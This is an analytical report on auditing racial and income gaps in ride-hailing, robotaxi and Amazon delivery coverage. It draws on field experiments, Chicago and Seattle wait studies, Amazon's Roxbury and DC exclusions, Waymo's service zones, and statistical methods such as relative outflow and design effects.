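Paired test riders are the best way to detect a driver's prejudice. Researchers send out people who differ in perceived race but are otherwise as alike as possible, and record how long each waits and whether the driver cancels. Because test riders always request a ride, these tests can't measure how many residents have stopped requesting them. They are also expensive, so most tests cover only a few places and a few hundred or a few thousand rides.

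### Los Angeles: wide reach

In Transfers Magazine's *The Equalizer*, Brown describes a two-part study of Los Angeles. The first part covered over 6.3 million Lyft rides, all those that started or ended in the county during three months in the fall of 2016. Lyft reached census tracts that were home to 99.8 percent of the county's population, a real improvement on the taxi industry, which had a history of avoiding some neighborhoods. But a tract can count as reached even if it had very few rides, so the figure is close to a measure of service area and doesn't measure how long people waited or how often they failed to get a car.

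Because each record included an anonymous rider number, Brown could also study where riders lived. Otherwise, a poor neighborhood with popular bars might look well served even if most of the riders lived elsewhere. After controlling for other neighborhood characteristics, Brown found no evidence that Lyft gave less service to neighborhoods because of their income or racial majority. Riders from low-income and majority-Black neighborhoods took more trips per person. Those from majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic neighborhoods took fewer, possibly because more residents lacked a smartphone or bank account.

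Car ownership was the strongest predictor of use. Every 10 percent increase in the share of households without a car was associated with a 7 percent increase in trips per user. It is hard to treat frequent use as a sign of good service, because people without a car have more reason to put up with a long wait, like the captive bus passengers in the model described earlier. Trips per user also leaves out people who don't use the service, so Brown recommends that cities track users per resident, along with vehicles per resident and waiting times.

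Barajas and Brown studied whether ride-hailing in Chicago made up for poor public transit. Streetsblog SF's *Myth Buster* (2020) reports that Uber and Lyft weren't filling gaps in transit service, although pickups on weekend nights followed a slightly different pattern. A company can serve nearly every tract and still provide few rides in the places that need them most.

### Chicago and Seattle: waits that disagree

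In late 2014, Thebault-Spieker, Terveen and Hecht, in *Towards a Geographic Understanding of the Sharing Economy*, measured expected waits for UberX, Uber's standard service, in Cook County, which contains Chicago. They queried Uber every hour for seven days for the expected wait at the center of each census tract, then averaged up to 168 estimates for each of 1,038 tracts. The averages were under 3 minutes in the dense urban core and over 10 minutes in distant suburbs. Another 275 tracts, somewhat poorer on average, were outside the area where UberX operated. These tracts had no waits to measure, so the comparison left out the worst-served places.

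A tract's wait is rarely independent of the waits next door, because the same cars serve both. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues therefore used a spatial Durbin model, a regression that includes each tract's neighbors. In simplified form,

$$w = \rho\,\bar{w} + b_1 x + b_2\,\bar{x} + \text{other terms}$$

where $w$ is a tract's average wait, $x$ is its income on a scale that rises by 1 with each doubling, and the bars mark averages over the adjoining tracts. The model treats population density in the same way. Since each tract's wait affects its neighbors' waits, which then affect its own, the effect of doubling incomes everywhere is

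$$\frac{b_1+b_2}{1-\rho}$$

Within the city of Chicago, $b_1$ was 5.3 seconds, $b_2$ was −14.6 seconds and $\rho$ was 0.95, which gives a fall of about 3 minutes. Nearly all of the fall came from other tracts' incomes, and a tract's own income had no significant effect. A poor tract surrounded by rich ones should therefore get quick service, while service may improve little in a tract that grows richer in the middle of a large poor area. This gives auditors a reason to examine a tract together with its surroundings.

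Thebault-Spieker and colleagues describe the result as a 190-second fall in waiting time if a tract's neighbors doubled their income. In a model of this kind, though, the figure adds up the effects of every other tract in the city, so doubling incomes only in the adjoining tracts would shorten waits by less. The figure is also very sensitive to $\rho$. The same coefficients would give 154 seconds at 0.94 and 232 at 0.96.

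The model gave a similar result for race. If the area around a tract went from having no white residents to only white residents, its expected wait would fall by 317 seconds. But the white share was strongly correlated with income, and Thebault-Spieker and colleagues included only one of them in the model at a time, so they couldn't separate the two effects. When they included the suburbs, density mattered more. Doubling the density of the surrounding area cut waits by about 70 seconds, while the effect of income was only marginally significant.

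Hughes and MacKenzie (2016), in *Transportation network company wait times in Greater Seattle*, compared waits across neighborhoods. Each additional $10,000 of average neighborhood income was associated with a 2.3 percent longer expected wait for UberX, according to the University of Washington's *Uber service faster in low-income Seattle neighborhoods, initial study finds* (2016). On a five-minute wait, that is about 7 seconds. Neighborhoods with more minority residents had longer waits at some times of day and shorter ones at others, so the average effect was close to zero and hid both differences.

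Part of the disagreement may come from the controls. The Seattle study adjusted for the density of both jobs and residents, while the Chicago model included only residents. Cars gather where people work, so if Chicago's wealthier areas are closer to offices, the model may have attributed an effect of jobs to income. The cities also differ. Chicago is one of the most segregated in the country, and Carnegie Mellon University notes that its Black residents are concentrated on the South Side, far from the busy downtown where drivers gather. Findings about neighborhood income in one city are therefore a poor guide to other cities.

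### When drivers treat riders differently

In the second part of the study, Brown looked for prejudice against individual riders. Between October and December 2017, 18 students of similar age, dress and app rating hailed more than 1,700 Uber, Lyft and taxi rides from two central locations near a light rail line. Ride-hail cars took an average of 5.6 minutes to arrive, and taxis took 24.3 minutes. Only four of 1,271 ride-hail requests failed, compared with nearly 20 percent of taxi requests.

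Black students got worse service than white students from Lyft, Uber and taxis, but the gap was smaller with Lyft and Uber. Black students waited 64 seconds longer for Lyft, 52 seconds longer for Uber and 10 and a half minutes longer for taxis. Drivers were also more likely to cancel on them, by 4 percentage points for Uber and Lyft and by 11 points for taxis.

Cancellations alone probably don't explain the extra wait. If each one adds five minutes to a rider's wait, a 4-point difference in cancellation rates adds an average of only 12 seconds. Lyft drivers could see a rider's name and photo before accepting, so some may have turned down Black students without leaving a cancellation in the record. Uber drivers saw only the rating at that stage. Some of the Uber gap may come from drivers who accepted and then delayed the pickup, or from differences among the students, because there were only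 18 of them across four racial groups.

Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2021), in *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, avoided that last problem by changing the name instead of the person. They sent passengers in Boston on nearly 1,000 rides over controlled routes, randomly assigning each ride an account with either an African American-sounding or a white-sounding name. Uber drivers, who saw the name only after accepting, were twice as likely to cancel on passengers with African American-sounding names. Names had no effect on Lyft cancellations, which Ge and colleagues expected because Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting. The extra cancellations on Uber didn't lead to measurably longer waits. However, Thebault-Spieker and colleagues say an earlier version of the research reported longer waits in Seattle for riders with African American-sounding names, so the Boston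 result on waiting may not hold everywhere.

Researchers with access to a company's systems can run much larger tests. *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination* (Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment inside Uber's app, run with co-authors from the company. The trial's registration (Knittel, 2024) lists 10,800 drivers in Boston, Los Angeles and Seattle, with 100 to 1,000 trips each, between September and November 2018. Among drivers who used the ordinary app, the more common a passenger's name was among African Americans, the more likely the driver was to cancel. Among drivers who saw the passenger's rating in larger type, the racial gap disappeared. Showing the name before the driver accepted made little difference.

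The trial covered over a million trips, about a thousand times as many as the Boston field test. But its results appeared six years after it ended, and the data aren't public. A city that relied on voluntary research like this might wait a long time for an answer.

### What remains without a driver

The Los Angeles and Boston field tests each compared riders in the same places, so they couldn't have detected a gap between neighborhoods. Because the app queries in Chicago involved no riders, they couldn't have revealed prejudice among drivers. The two sets of results are compatible, and a resident of the South Side could face both problems.

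*Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination* (Cobb, Mohan and colleagues, 2024) estimates the size of each by simulating ride-hailing in Chicago. It first finds that just over 3 percent of drivers would have to discriminate to produce the cancellation gaps seen in field experiments. Such a small group can matter because ordinary cancellations are rare. If drivers normally cancel 3 percent of trips, and another 3 percent of drivers cancel on every Black rider, the rate for Black riders roughly doubles.

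In the simulation, driver discrimination added less than a minute to the average gap in waits between Black and white riders, because the app quickly found another car after a cancellation and gave priority to customers who had waited a long time. Even without driver discrimination, Black riders waited about 50 percent longer than white riders because of where they lived, which would be an extra 2.5 minutes per trip if white riders waited 5 minutes. Cobb and colleagues estimate that having the same waits as white riders would save Black riders time worth $4.2 million to $7.0 million a year.

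Robotaxis would remove the smaller of these two causes, because there would be no driver to accept a ride, see the rider's name and cancel. A company's software could still treat riders differently if it had data that revealed race. Removing the driver also doesn't change where people live or how far they are from the nearest idle car. A robotaxi fleet could reduce the 50 percent gap by stationing more cars on the South Side, but the gap could grow if the fleet were much smaller than Uber's and positioned its cars based on past trips. The Chicago simulation doesn't show which would happen, because it modeled services like Uber and Lyft. It was also based on rides people had taken, so it left out any South Side residents whom long waits had already discouraged from requesting rides.

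### Earnings by neighborhood

Human drivers tend to work where the pay is better, so a gap in earnings can give early warning of a gap in service. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used Chicago's public trip records from 2018 to 2023 to calculate how much passengers paid per hour of driving in each region. In 2019, trips in the Central region brought in about $60 an hour, 7 to 13 percent more than in the lowest-paying region, the Northwest Side. By 2023, Central trips brought in $95 to $98 an hour, 30 to 40 percent more than trips on the Far Southwest Side.

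In the model of drivers' choices described earlier, a fall in relative pay would draw cars out of the far south and lengthen waits there. Yet the South Side and the Far Southeast Side each accounted for a larger share of the city's trips in 2023 than in 2019, and the Far Southwest Side's share of pickups rose from 1.3 to 2.0 percent. Records of completed trips can't show whether service there improved despite the wider pay gap or demand grew faster than the supply of cars.

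Passenger payments are also only a stand-in for drivers' pay. They include the company's cut, which for Uber averaged 29.3 percent worldwide in the second quarter of 2023 and may differ between neighborhoods. Counting only the hours spent driving with a passenger leaves out the unpaid time between passengers, which economies of density affect most.

Dang and colleagues constructed hypothetical drivers to estimate earnings over a whole working day, because the city removes anything that would link two trips to the same person. Their program built each driver's day by linking trips that began within 15 minutes and a mile of the previous drop-off, up to 8 hours or 25 trips. It then grouped drivers with similar habits. In one week of August 2023, one group made about half of its trips on the Far Southeast Side and South Side and earned an estimated $26.76 an hour, compared with $31.00 to $46.40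 for the other groups. Dang and colleagues report the group's earnings as $12.74 an hour in their text, but their table lists that figure as the amount per trip.

These hourly estimates assume that every driver waited 15 minutes before every trip, wherever the trip began. The southern group's trips lasted about 15 minutes, so its drivers took in about $19 an hour if they spent 25 minutes between passengers, and about $34 if they spent 8 minutes, which is more than several of the other groups. The study is good evidence that passengers' payments per hour of driving diverged between regions after 2019, but much weaker evidence of what drivers earned in a day. To determine that, an auditor would need the company's records of idle and pickup time.

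### Measuring a simulated fleet

*Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) applies similar measurements to the software that coordinates automated fleets, using simulations on the road networks of three cities, including San Francisco and Manhattan. It compares each trip's actual travel time with the time it would take on empty roads. It sorts trips into ten equal groups by empty-road time and compares regions only after accounting for trip length, which avoids the problem that distorted fares per mile in Chicago. It also looks separately at where trips start and end, which would reveal a district that is easy to reach but slow to leave.

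These simulations count delay as time spent on the road and leave out time spent waiting for a car, so a district could do well on this measure and still have poor coverage. The researchers took the simulated trips from past records, such as taxi trips in San Francisco, to preserve the uneven pattern of real travel. As a result, the simulated fleet gets few requests, and has few chances to fail, in places where taxis rarely went. An auditor could rerun such a simulation with trips based on where people live and work to check whether the fleet would serve the neighborhoods that the old records leave out.

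## Reading the boundaries of delivery and robotaxi zones

A district outside a company's service area has no waits or cancellations to measure, which is why the Chicago study of Uber left out 275 census tracts. An auditor can still study the boundary by asking who drew it, what data they used and whether anyone checked who lived on the other side. The best field evidence concerns Amazon, which has twice given mostly Black neighborhoods slower delivery than the places around them. Robotaxi companies publish maps of their zones, but no one appears to have rigorously compared them with census data.

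### How companies draw a service area

In 2016, Amazon told GeekWire, a technology news site, that where it could offer same-day delivery depended on the distance to the nearest warehouse, local demand, the number of Prime members (people who pay Amazon a subscription, partly for faster shipping) and whether its carriers could deliver until 9 p.m. every day, including Sundays. Local demand matters because each delivery costs less when there are more of them in the same area, an effect called economies of density. The delivery hours depend on other companies. If a carrier has no Sunday evening route through a neighborhood, the neighborhood may be excluded from same-day delivery without anyone at Amazon having considered it.

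Counting members can also create a loop like the one in trip forecasts. In an invented example, a company offers same-day delivery only in ZIP codes that would produce at least 50 orders a day, and each member household places a same-day order once every 100 days on average. Two ZIP codes have 20,000 households each. In the first, 30 percent of households are members, which would produce 60 orders a day. In the second, 20 percent are, which would produce 40, so only the first gets the service. If same-day delivery would have raised membership in the second to 28 percent, that ZIP code would have produced 56 orders a day. The company never finds this out, because residents have less reason to join without the service.

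Robotaxi companies generally map streets in detail and test on them before carrying the public, and they need somewhere nearby to charge and clean the cars. They also need permits, which can exclude particular roads within a zone, as California's freeway ban did in November 2026.

Crime and damage can affect both kinds of service. For example, Waymo suspended rides in Los Angeles during civil unrest in June 2025. A company that uses incident reports to draw a lasting boundary should divide the number of incidents by the number of trips or deliveries. A district with ten attacks in 100,000 deliveries has a lower risk than one with two in 5,000, but it would look worse on a map of raw counts.

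### Amazon's same-day map in 2016

In November 2015, the Bloomberg journalists Spencer Soper and David Ingold were calculating how many people Amazon's new same-day service could reach. Ingold, who had worked as a reporter in Chicago, noticed that it left out the city's South Side. Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016) describes what they did next. Amazon's website let shoppers check only one ZIP code at a time, but the page's source code contained the whole list. The Bloomberg team copied it and compared the delivery boundaries with census data on race for block groups, which are smaller than tracts. They used mapping software to calculate how much of each block group fell inside the boundary.

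Census estimates for such small areas are rough. One Chicago block group had an estimated 687 Black residents, with a margin of error of 389. The relative error is much smaller for a whole city. If 100 block groups had the same estimate and their errors were independent, the total would be 68,700 with a margin of 3,890, or about 6 percent.

When Bloomberg published the results on April 21, 2016, 77.6 million people lived in ZIP codes with Amazon's same-day delivery. GeekWire reports that in Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where Amazon offered it. In New York, the service covered all of Manhattan, Brooklyn and Staten Island but left out the Bronx and some majority-Black neighborhoods in Queens. *Amazon Prime Relents on Same-Day Delivery to Roxbury* (Darrow, 2016) reports that in Chicago, the service reached about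 2.2 million people and excluded about half a million on the mostly Black South Side.

The most striking map was Boston's, where Amazon offered same-day delivery to the whole city except the three ZIP codes of Roxbury, where about 59 percent of residents were Black and 15 percent white. Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury* quoted Craig Berman, an Amazon vice president, who called Roxbury "an anomaly" and said of the company's maps, "Demographics play no role in it. Zero."

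Amazon gave in within days. On April 26, the Boston mayor's office announced that the company would keep excluding Roxbury, then announced about three hours later that Amazon would serve the neighborhood after all. Senator Ed Markey had written to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, that day. Amazon then promised service in the Bronx and the South Side. According to the trade publication Retail Dive, Amazon had told the Congressional Black Caucus by early May that it would cover every ZIP code in its same-day cities and in any city it added later. Bloomberg kept monitoring Amazon's ZIP code list with a script that compared it with the previous version several times a day.

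### Telling a decision from an unquestioned proposal

Distance alone can't explain why Amazon left Roxbury out of its same-day delivery area in Boston. Amazon served ZIP codes on every side of Roxbury, so a van driving from a warehouse through Roxbury would reach a served area farther away. A rule against Black neighborhoods doesn't fit the map either. *Amazon offers same-day delivery to every Boston neighborhood, except Roxbury* (2016) points out that Amazon served Mattapan, which was 85 percent African American, and nearby majority-minority cities such as Lawrence and Chelsea.

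The remaining possible explanations are the number of members, the carriers, or a decision specific to Roxbury. The journalists couldn't check these because Amazon refused to give Bloomberg data on where its members and warehouses were. When Amazon agreed to serve Roxbury, it said a local carrier would start within weeks. This quick reversal is some evidence that carriers could have served the neighborhood all along, but it doesn't show that the service would have covered its costs.

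Retail Dive said it was unclear whether Amazon had noticed the racial pattern before Bloomberg reported it. An auditor with access to the company's files could find out, and also learn whether a person chose the boundary or accepted one that a program generated.

| Record | Suggests a deliberate boundary | Suggests an unquestioned proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The program's score for each ZIP code | The excluded ZIP code passed the cutoff, but someone removed it | Every excluded ZIP code fell below the cutoff |
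| History of the cutoff | Someone raised it just enough to drop one district | The same cutoff applied in every city |
| Edits to the map | A named employee changed one district | The program produced the whole map in one run |
| Messages approving the map | Staff discussed the district | Staff approved the full list without mentioning it |
| Customer-service instructions | Staff received a prepared explanation for that district | Staff had no instructions about it |

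An auditor can best start with the scores, rerunning the program to see whether it reproduces the map. A ZIP code that passes every stated test and still lacks service needs another explanation. The files should also show whether anyone compared the map with census data before launch. If someone did and the company went ahead, people noticed the gap and left it alone, even if a program proposed it. People also choose the criteria and the cutoff, so a company can't attribute the result entirely to its software.

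When several companies exclude the same area, its residents can be left with no service at all. Boston magazine noted that a number of food delivery apps claimed to serve the city but left out Mattapan and Dorchester, the latter being the city's largest and most diverse neighborhood. An auditor should therefore overlay all the companies' zones and count the residents whom none of them serve. The count would not explain why the companies excluded the same areas. They may have decided separately, copied one another, or relied on the same data.

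### The Washington exclusion

Amazon's 2016 pledge was about where it offered a service, and a company can keep such a pledge while coverage gets much worse. On December 4, 2024, the District of Columbia sued Amazon over deliveries to ZIP codes 20019 and 20020, east of the Anacostia River. Axios' *D.C. sues Amazon for excluding majority Black ZIP codes from Prime delivery* lists Anacostia, Deanwood, Kenilworth and Fort Dupont among their neighborhoods. About 48,000 Prime members lived in the two ZIP codes, nearly half the population.

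According to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8*, Amazon decided in June 2022 to stop using its own branded trucks in the two ZIP codes, which it internally called an "exclusion". It handed all Prime deliveries there to outside carriers such as UPS and the US Postal Service, which it knew were often slower. Residents could still order and paid the full Prime price of $139 a year or $14.99 a month.

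| Prime packages delivered within two days | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code 20019 | Over 72%, both ZIP codes together | 25% |
| ZIP code 20020 | Over 72%, both ZIP codes together | 24% |
| Whole District | Lower than in 2023 | About 74% |

The before-and-after figures are stronger evidence than a map of Amazon's service area, which would have shown no change. A citywide shortage of drivers or trucks can't explain the fall, because two-day delivery became more common across the District over the same period.

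The suit claimed that Amazon violated the District's consumer-protection law by deceptively advertising fast delivery to people who would seldom receive it. It also claimed that Amazon's representatives deceived members who complained, by telling them the delays were "never on purpose" or implying that they were one-time problems. The Attorney General, Brian Schwalb, accepted that a company may change its operations to protect workers, but said that businesses "cannot implement those decisions in secret" (quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Accused Of Duping Prime Subs In Washington, D.C*). Amazon's website did warn that "not all benefits and speeds are available in all areas", but didn't name the areas.

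Amazon replied that it had acted only to protect drivers, after "specific and targeted acts" against people delivering its packages. It called the claims of discrimination and deception "categorically false" and said that customers always saw an expected delivery date before they paid. Amazon also said that since 2022 it had delivered nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products to the two ZIP codes within two days, according to Hadero (2024), in *Lawsuit*. That figure doesn't contradict the District's percentages, because it is a count of fast deliveries without a total to compare it with.

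The safety concern has some support. *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits* (Washington Examiner, 2024) cites a company source who said drivers had been victims of carjackings and armed robberies in Wards 7 and 8, which contain the two ZIP codes. It also reports that carjackings in those wards doubled in 2023. That increase came after the June 2022 decision, so it could justify keeping the exclusion but can't explain why Amazon began it. To test the defense, an auditor would need Amazon's incident reports from before June 2022. The auditor could then check whether other ZIP codes with as many attacks per delivery kept their Amazon trucks, and whether the company had considered narrower changes, such as delivering only in daylight.

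The case ended in a settlement, according to the Attorney General's announcement of October 1, 2026, reprinted in *DC AG* (Prince Of Petworth, 2026). Amazon agreed to refund $7.25 million in membership fees and pay a $1 million penalty. Affected members are to get back nearly half of what they paid for Prime during the exclusion, which Amazon ended in April 2026. The settlement also includes safeguards so that customers can make informed decisions if Amazon excludes areas again. As described, the settlement addresses secrecy but doesn't forbid another exclusion.

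Other cities may have had the same problem. Eight days after the District sued, residents of the two ZIP codes filed a proposed class action, *King v. Amazon*. It alleges that Amazon secretly imposed such exclusions in ZIP codes across the country, according to *Amazon Lawsuit Alleges Prime Members in Certain Zip Codes Denied Fast Shipping*. Auditors elsewhere therefore have a reason to compare delivery times by ZIP code, although the details in the allegation come from Washington.

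The Washington exclusion contrasts with emergent exclusion. One company made the decision, named it and later defended it as a "deliberate choice". The gap didn't depend on how several vehicles, fleets or programs responded to one another. It would have been emergent if, say, drivers working for many contractors had each started turning down routes in the two ZIP codes until deliveries slowed. Residents would have waited just as long, but the District would have had no secret decision to point to.

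The 2016 maps are harder to classify. Amazon chose the criteria, but the outcome also depended on where members had joined and where carriers were willing to work. Still, one company could fix the problem by changing one list, which isn't possible when drivers choose where to go.

Timing can help an auditor distinguish these cases. A decision usually produces a sudden drop that stops at a ZIP code line. In the earlier example of a program that followed past trips, access in the spread-out district fell gradually over 20 months. The District of Columbia published only annual figures, so the public can't see how abruptly deliveries slowed after June 2022, although Amazon's daily records would show it.

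### What robotaxi maps can show

Nobody appears to have analyzed robotaxi zones the way Bloomberg analyzed same-day delivery zones. Comparing an early map of Waymo's Los Angeles zone with a map of incomes suggests that the company favored wealthy places such as Santa Monica over South Los Angeles. That may be true, but a comparison by eye is weak evidence. Maps show land area, not population, so a large, thinly populated hillside can look more important than a crowded neighborhood. Counting every poor area in the region as excluded is also unfair, because some are dozens of miles from the original zone and no company would have started there.

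An auditor who counts residents must still choose which ones to include, and that choice can change the result. Suppose a city has 300,000 Black and 600,000 white residents, and a robotaxi zone covers half of each group, so there is no gap within the city. The surrounding suburbs have another 100,000 Black and 1.4 million white residents, none of them in the zone. Across the whole region, the zone covers 37.5 percent of Black residents and 15 percent of white residents, so the company seems to favor Black riders. Yet if the company skipped one Black neighborhood in the middle of its zone, as Amazon did in Boston, the regional figures might barely change. The auditor should report both the city and regional figures and look separately for unserved districts surrounded by served ones.

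People who live inside a zone may still be unable to get a ride. When Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, it admitted riders gradually after tens of thousands had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). If people in some neighborhoods hear about sign-ups later or are less likely to join, they may get access later even though the map includes them.

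Research on shared scooters suggests one way to study coverage inside a zone. *Spatial Equity of Micromobility Systems* (2022) compares bike-share in Washington, where planners choose the dock locations, with scooters, which sit wherever the last rider or the company's crew left them. It counts the available vehicles in each census block group, then compares block groups by income, race, and whether they belong to an Equity Emphasis Area, a regional planning board's label for places with many low-income and minority residents. Researchers could use the same method to compare where a company says its robotaxis operate with where the empty ones wait.

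### A stage of rollout, or a lasting gap

Companies often answer complaints about a boundary by saying that the service is new. Berman said so in 2016. Bloomberg asked him when the missing ZIP codes would get same-day delivery, and he gave no timetable and said, "We'll get there." *Reflections on Amazon same-day delivery excluding Roxbury* (2018) quotes Bloomberg's reply that Amazon had announced 12 more same-day cities since the journalists first contacted it in February, without adding the excluded majority-Black ZIP codes in the cities it already served.

 

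A young service can't reach everyone at once, though *Reflections on Amazon same-day delivery excluding Roxbury* dismisses this explanation as a "cop-out". To tell a delay from an exclusion, an auditor can record when each district joins the zone and calculate each group's coverage over time. Suppose a zone covers 40 percent of white residents and 20 percent of Black residents at launch, 70 and 50 percent a year later, and 90 and 70 percent after two years. The share of Black residents covered has more than tripled, yet the gap is still 20 points. Black residents reached 70 percent coverage about a year after white residents did. The gap will close if expansion continues once nearly all white residents have service, but it will last if the company stops expanding after the second year.

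Waymo has expanded often enough to make this calculation possible. In June 2025, it added parts of the San Francisco Peninsula, including South San Francisco, San Bruno and Burlingame, as well as Palo Alto and Menlo Park in Silicon Valley. Hawkins reports that it also added Echo Park, Silver Lake, Playa del Rey and Ladera Heights in Los Angeles. Ladera Heights is affluent and has long had a large Black population, so an auditor would need to examine race and income separately. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

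Those expansions show that Waymo's early boundaries partly reflected an early stage of its rollout, but not whether poorer or mostly Black districts waited longer than others at the same distance from the original zone. Square miles are a poor guide to that, since a company can add a lot of land in wealthy suburbs while leaving out a small, crowded district.

### What California's reports reveal

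California requires robotaxi companies to send the Public Utilities Commission quarterly reports on their passenger service. According to Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (2026), the public versions are "highly redacted" because the companies claim confidentiality. For August 2023 through December 2025, Abdelhalim could use only monthly statewide totals of trips, passengers and miles. The reports divide the miles into those driven while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup, and with a passenger aboard.

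The totals do offer some field evidence about an automated fleet. Over about 13.8 million trips, Waymo's cars drove 53.6 percent of their miles with a passenger. Miles without a passenger fell from about 5.1 per trip in August 2023 to 2.8 at the end of 2025. The share of miles spent driving to pickups also fell. Abdelhalim thinks this is probably because a larger fleet and more riders let Waymo spread its cars more evenly. That is what one would expect from economies of density, although better dispatch software could also have contributed.

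Statewide averages can't show whether every district benefited. An average of 2.8 empty miles per trip could mean 2.8 on every trip, or 2.4 on nine trips in ten and 6.4 on the tenth. If the longer drives all went to the same few neighborhoods, residents there would have much worse coverage than the average suggests.

Waymo's public filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists the 6,298 census tracts mentioned earlier, which are over two-thirds of California's total of about 9,100. Without the missing trip counts, readers could learn little about who can get a ride by comparing the list with census data.

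## Testing whether a coverage gap is discriminatory

Even if California published the trip counts missing from Waymo's filing, a low count in a district could mean either that residents want few rides or that poor service has discouraged them. Even Waymo's records leave out people who no longer open the app.

Research on shared bikes and scooters suggests that these missing people aren't spread evenly. In *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, Zhao and Luo (2026) count 22.8 bike-share stations per 10,000 residents in the richest fifth of Manhattan neighborhoods and 6.3 in the poorest fifth. They warn against treating low ridership in poor neighborhoods as weak demand. *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) estimates how many people in Berlin wanted a shared scooter during the evening peak but couldn't get one. These people tended to make up a larger share of demand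 where recorded demand was lower. If ride-hailing works the same way, recorded requests understate demand most in the districts with the fewest requests.

Zhao and Luo try to correct for this when predicting demand at new stations. They train their software to avoid large differences in predicted demand per resident between richer and poorer areas. That may help a planner who has already decided to distribute stations more evenly, but it assumes part of what an auditor needs to find out.

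### Trips in and trips out

Relative outflow gets around the problem by using trips that end in a district to estimate how many people want to leave it. People take rides far more often than they move home, so over a month about as many people should want to leave a district as to enter it. If those two numbers are equal, they cancel:

$$\frac{\text{trips out}/\text{people wanting to leave}}{\text{trips in}/\text{people wanting to enter}} = \frac{\text{trips out}}{\text{trips in}}$$

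The left side compares access for trips out of the district with access for trips into it. The right side needs only completed trips.

Suppose a fleet brings 1,000 trips into a district and takes 600 out. Its relative outflow is 0.6, so about 400 people who arrived in its cars left some other way. The ratio is the same whether they opened the app and gave up or never opened it. The fleet's cars are probably hard to get there, but the district might instead have an unusually good train for the return trip.

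A rival's figures help to separate these explanations. If a second fleet makes 1,000 trips into the district and 970 out, a good train service can't easily explain the first fleet's 600, because it should have drawn riders away from both. The comparison works even if public transit differs between districts, as long as it affects both fleets' riders alike. But it also hides any failing that the fleets share. If both had a relative outflow of 0.6, the auditor couldn't tell whether the train service was good or both fleets were hard to get.

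The auditor also has to leave out trips that start and end inside the district. If the first fleet also made 3,000 of these trips, counting them would bring it to 3,600 pickups and 4,000 drop-offs, raising the ratio to 0.9 and hiding the gap.

Ghili and Kumar calculated that in July 2017, Lyft's relative outflow in Staten Island, New York's least densely populated borough, was 0.64, while Uber's was 0.95. At the time, Lyft provided 2.2 million rides a month across the city and Uber provided about 8.6 million. A year later, Lyft had grown by more than half, and its figures in Staten Island were close to Uber's throughout the day. Via, the smallest of the three companies, had a relative outflow of 0.13 there in June 2018.

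Ghili and Kumar then analyzed rides on all three platforms from July 2017 to December 2019, using the 263 zones the city uses for taxi records. Zones with more drop-offs per square mile had higher relative outflows, even though drop-offs are the denominator of relative outflow. Doubling the density of drop-offs was associated with a relative outflow about 5 or 6 percent higher, depending on the controls. In a separate analysis by borough, the difference between dense and sparse boroughs was wider for smaller platforms.

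They tested several other explanations:

- If differences in transit between boroughs were responsible, the pattern should disappear among zones in the same borough. It didn't.
- Residential and commercial areas have different daily rhythms, but the pattern also held among zones of the same type. Alphabet City in Manhattan and Riverdale in the Bronx are both residential and both have their highest relative outflow in the morning, yet Alphabet City's is much higher overall.
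- Commuting hours can't explain Lyft's low figure in Staten Island, because it was below Uber's all day.
- Lyft's drivers may live in busier areas, and Via has a different business model. But the link with size also appeared when Ghili and Kumar compared each platform with itself as its size changed.
- If the companies were quietly dividing up the city, each should have favored different areas. All three favored the busy ones.

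These checks are good evidence that density and platform size affect access, but they don't test for racial discrimination. The Bronx, where most residents are Black or Latino, also departs from the pattern. Ghili and Kumar estimate that in July 2017 Uber's relative outflow there was about 0.85 and Lyft's about 0.93, so the larger platform did worse. An auditor could add each zone's racial makeup to the same regression.

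Relative outflow can also understate a gap. Someone who skips a trip to Staten Island because getting back would be hard appears in neither count. People probably also give up more readily on short trips within the district, which the method doesn't count, than on longer trips out of it.

Ghili and Kumar estimate that growth evened out access in New York only until a platform provided about 3.3 to 3.65 million rides a month. Waymo provided half a million trips a week in November 2026, or just over 2 million a month across all its cities. The threshold won't apply exactly to other cities or to centrally dispatched cars, but robotaxi fleets are still small enough for the method to be worth trying. It would require counts of trips by origin and destination.

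### A worked test

Suppose an auditor has records of 10,000 requests from mostly Black districts and 10,000 from mostly white ones. Fleets served 82 percent of the first group and 91 percent of the second. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 18 percent of requests in the mostly Black districts went unserved, twice the 9 percent in the mostly white ones. Service in the mostly Black districts would fail the rule only if it fell below 73 percent, when requests there would be three times as likely to go unserved. The auditor should report both rates and not only their ratio.

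These figures also leave out people who gave up before requesting a car. If there were 5,000 of them in the mostly Black districts and 1,000 in the others, access would be 55 and 83 percent, respectively. The ratio would be 0.66, which clearly fails the test.

Next, the auditor checks whether the 9-point gap could be due to chance. The usual measure is the standard error, the typical size of random variation in an estimate. If every request were independent, it would be

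$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0048$$

or 0.48 percentage points. The gap would be about 19 standard errors, far beyond the roughly two that researchers usually require.

But requests from the same census tract aren't independent, because they depend on the same nearby cars and the same traffic. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives a standard correction called the design effect,

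$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

where $n$ is the number of requests per tract and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same tract. Suppose each group consists of 20 tracts with 500 requests each, and $\rho$ is 0.05. That sounds negligible, but it means that the service rate in a typical tract differs from its group's average by 6 to 9 points. The design effect is about 26. The standard error grows by the square root of that, to about 2.4 points, and the gap shrinks from 19 standard errors to 3.7.

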